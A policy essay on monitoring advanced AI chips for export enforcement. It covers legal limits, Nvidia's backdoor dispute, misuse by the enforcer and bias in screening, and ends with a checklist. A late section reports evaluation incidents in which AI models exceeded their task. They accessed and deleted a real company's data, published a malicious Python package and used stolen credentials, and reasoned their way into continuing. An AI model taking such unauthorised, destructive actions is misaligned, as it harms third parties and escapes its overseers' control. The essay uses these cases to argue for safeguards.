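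Lu argues that requiring providers to build a tool that breaks customers' encryption would be compelled speech under the First Amendment, because courts have treated some computer code as expression. The argument is unsettled, since Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone ended before a court decided the point, and some scholars think the First Amendment doesn't protect purely functional code. Requiring providers to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is also legally risky, because courts are most lenient about duties to disclose plain facts.

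The safest duty is therefore to report only facts the provider already has, such as the customer's identity, the chips used and the hours. Lu concedes that reporting less information makes it less useful to regulators. They could use those facts to add up a customer's computing across providers, but not to tell whether a job is an exempt recommender system. These protections are also limited abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property outside the US, so a Malaysian company with servers in Johor has to rely mainly on Malaysian law and its contracts.

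### The dispute over backdoors

Monitoring built into a chip worries foreign buyers more than records kept by a cloud provider. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways to access a device. According to TRT World, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had said the technology was mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

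Nvidia denied the claim that evening. Its longer reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. If a thief could use one stolen key to switch off all of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips, the lost computing would be worth nearly $1 billion a day at $2 per chip per hour.

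Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as an example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, says that an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in the chip in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever included it.

The comparison with Clipper is a good argument against kill switches but a weaker one against location checks. Clipper was designed to give access to private messages, whereas a chip's timed reply gives only a distance. Someone who broke into the location system might learn where chips were or fake their replies, but could not read or stop their work unless the same software had other functions. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that supporters of location checks also point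 to the location functions on iPhones. Nvidia replies that phone users control those features and can choose not to use them.

CAIS Action Fund's campaign page *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the act as requiring one. A company could still build a kill switch voluntarily. An outright ban would answer the objection better.

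Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has a read-only design. Nvidia says the program on each machine cannot change the machine's settings, and has published the source code so that customers can check what it collects. To verify a chip, the program sends signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. The read-only design also limits enforcement. TechSpot notes that Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden region but could not deactivate it. An enforcer would have to refuse further sales to the owner or prosecute, and the chip would keep working in the meantime.

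Published code shows what the program sends, but not what Nvidia does with the data. A later update could also give the program new powers. An independent laboratory could check that the installed program matches the published code and approve each change before release. The classifier needs faster updates than this approval process would allow, so it should run separately from the program that reads the chip.

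Nvidia originally called the service optional and contrasted it with controls that users can't refuse. Its plan to require foreign neoclouds to use the service weakens that contrast.

Secret monitoring makes it harder for buyers to trust the monitoring that is disclosed. Wccftech relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, and Nvidia responded that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Hidden trackers may catch smugglers who would have removed visible ones, but each discovery gives foreign buyers a reason to doubt later promises that chips contain nothing hidden. The industry association TechNet warns that the Chip Security Act could also raise concerns about data sovereignty, since it would involve remotely monitoring equipment in other countries.

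To reduce conflicts of interest, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check chips' locations. Some governments would distrust any organisation that BIS had approved, so the host country could appoint its own auditor. Both arrangements cost money and add another organisation that could leak the data.

### Misuse by the enforcer

A register of where every advanced chip is and who rents it would interest tax inspectors, intelligence agencies, trade negotiators and competitors with inside contacts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could centralise information and power. Monitoring can also be extended to new purposes without bad intent. Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence to help customers keep their chips healthy, and a year later presented it as a way to combat smuggling. The new purpose may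 be justified, but customers who had installed the software for their own benefit did not choose it.

A law can limit how monitoring data is used by listing the permitted uses and requiring a judge to approve any others. Officials who came across evidence of an unrelated crime would then sometimes have to wait for permission to use it.

The enforcer should also delete data it no longer needs. The rules themselves suggest how long it needs each kind of record, and one possible schedule is:

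| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw power readings | 90 days, or until a dispute ends | To answer alarms and run updated detectors |
| A customer's daily computing total | Three years | A split training run may last 18 months or more |
| A model's cumulative total | As long as the developer offers the model | Later fine-tuning counts under California's law |

This schedule prevents an enforcer who discovers a new disguise from looking for it in raw readings more than 90 days old.

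Officials can also misuse accurate alarms by acting on some and ignoring others. The programme should record who closed each alarm and why, and let an outside auditor examine a random sample. If officials inspected 60 of 100 foreign-owned sites but only 20 of 100 domestic sites with similar evidence against them, they should have to explain the difference. Publishing the audit immediately might reveal live investigations, so the auditor could report to legislators first and to the public a year later.

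Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, offers a useful model for an auditor's access. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. If a monitoring system can disable equipment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of that power. This makes abuse harder but delays the response to a real emergency.

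Most of the rules in this field are about China, so there is a particular danger that monitoring will treat people as suspicious because of their nationality. The remote-access rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not on anyone's birthplace or surname, but a model trained on past smuggling cases might still learn to treat a Chinese surname as a warning sign.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 Malaysian buyers divert chips, and six of those 10 have a director with a Chinese surname. More than a fifth of Malaysians are ethnic Chinese, so perhaps 2,000 of the honest buyers also have such a director. A tool that flagged buyers on this basis would wrongly flag about 2,000 companies to catch six smugglers.

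Screening software needs names to match companies with blacklists, but it should not use them to estimate risk. An auditor can test this by changing only the names in a file and checking whether the risk score changes. The test would miss other signs of ethnicity, such as the language of a company's documents, so the auditor should also compare false-alarm rates between ethnic groups. That comparison requires sensitive personal data, which the auditor should keep away from the enforcer.

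### AI agents that go beyond their task

All four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An agent that traces the owners of chip buyers will also encounter companies that share a name.

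In the more serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In later experiments, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

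Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The exercises told the models to attack computers, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. An agent that reads company registers has a much tamer task, but it might find a leaked password for a suspect's server and use it to finish the case. The configuration error does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Newer models do better, but in one simulated exercise they took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. At that rate, an enforcer can't rely on the model's judgement and should restrict what the agent can do.

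**Read-only access.** The agent should work on copies of records, with no connection that would let it alter the originals or enter other systems. The network has to enforce this, because the exercises stated that there was no internet access when there was. Someone should also test the barrier from inside before each new use. But copies go out of date, so a person or a simple program has to fetch new ones.

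An agent should have access only to one case and a fixed list of sources, with passwords that expire when the case closes. Its instructions should state the same limits. None of the prompts in the four incidents said which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. When a case leads to a register that isn't on the list, the agent will have to stop and wait for an analyst to add it.

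A separate system should record everything the agent does, in a form the agent can't edit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.

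The enforcer may find a problem in the logs only months later, so it also needs a monitor that blocks forbidden actions as they happen. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors, they reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A live monitor will sometimes block legitimate work. The logs will contain companies' secrets, so they need the same retention limits as other data.

**No automatic penalties.** An agent may write a report, but only an official should be able to suspend a licence or stop a shipment. In another of the incidents, a research model tested whether it was connected to the real internet and concluded that it was in a replica, even though most of the signs it found suggested the internet was real. An agent that suspects a buyer of being a front company might misread innocent records in the same way. The official should therefore read the main sources before the agent's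 conclusion, although a smuggler's shipment may leave during this review.

### A checklist for outsiders

Legislators, and companies deciding whether to accept monitoring, can use the questions below to judge a programme. Good answers to some questions don't make up for a bad answer to another, because an agent with permission to delete records can do serious damage even in a programme that protects privacy well. If an answer has to stay secret, an independent auditor should see it and publish a conclusion.

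| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who may use the data, and for what? | A list of uses set by law, and a log of requests from other agencies |
| Could an operator falsify the readings? | Results of a test in which a red team tried to |
| Who supplied the detector's training data? | A list of contributors, and results on recordings that the enforcer made itself |
| What happens if someone steals the detector? | A rehearsed plan to replace it, and its detection rate against an evader who has a copy |
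| What information leaves the site? | A complete list of outputs, checked by a laboratory that the operator also trusts |
| When does the enforcer need a warrant? | A written rule that separates usage records from content |
| When does it delete each kind of record? | Fixed dates, and an auditor's confirmation that the records are gone |
| Can the system disable a chip? | An independent inspection of the software and hardware |
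| Do names or nationality affect a risk score? | Results of name-changing tests, and false-alarm rates by group |
| Does it treat similar cases alike? | An auditor's review of a random sample that includes closed alarms |
| What can its AI agents change or reach? | Results of an attempt to get out from inside the agent's system |
| Can software impose a penalty? | The name of the official who approved each one |
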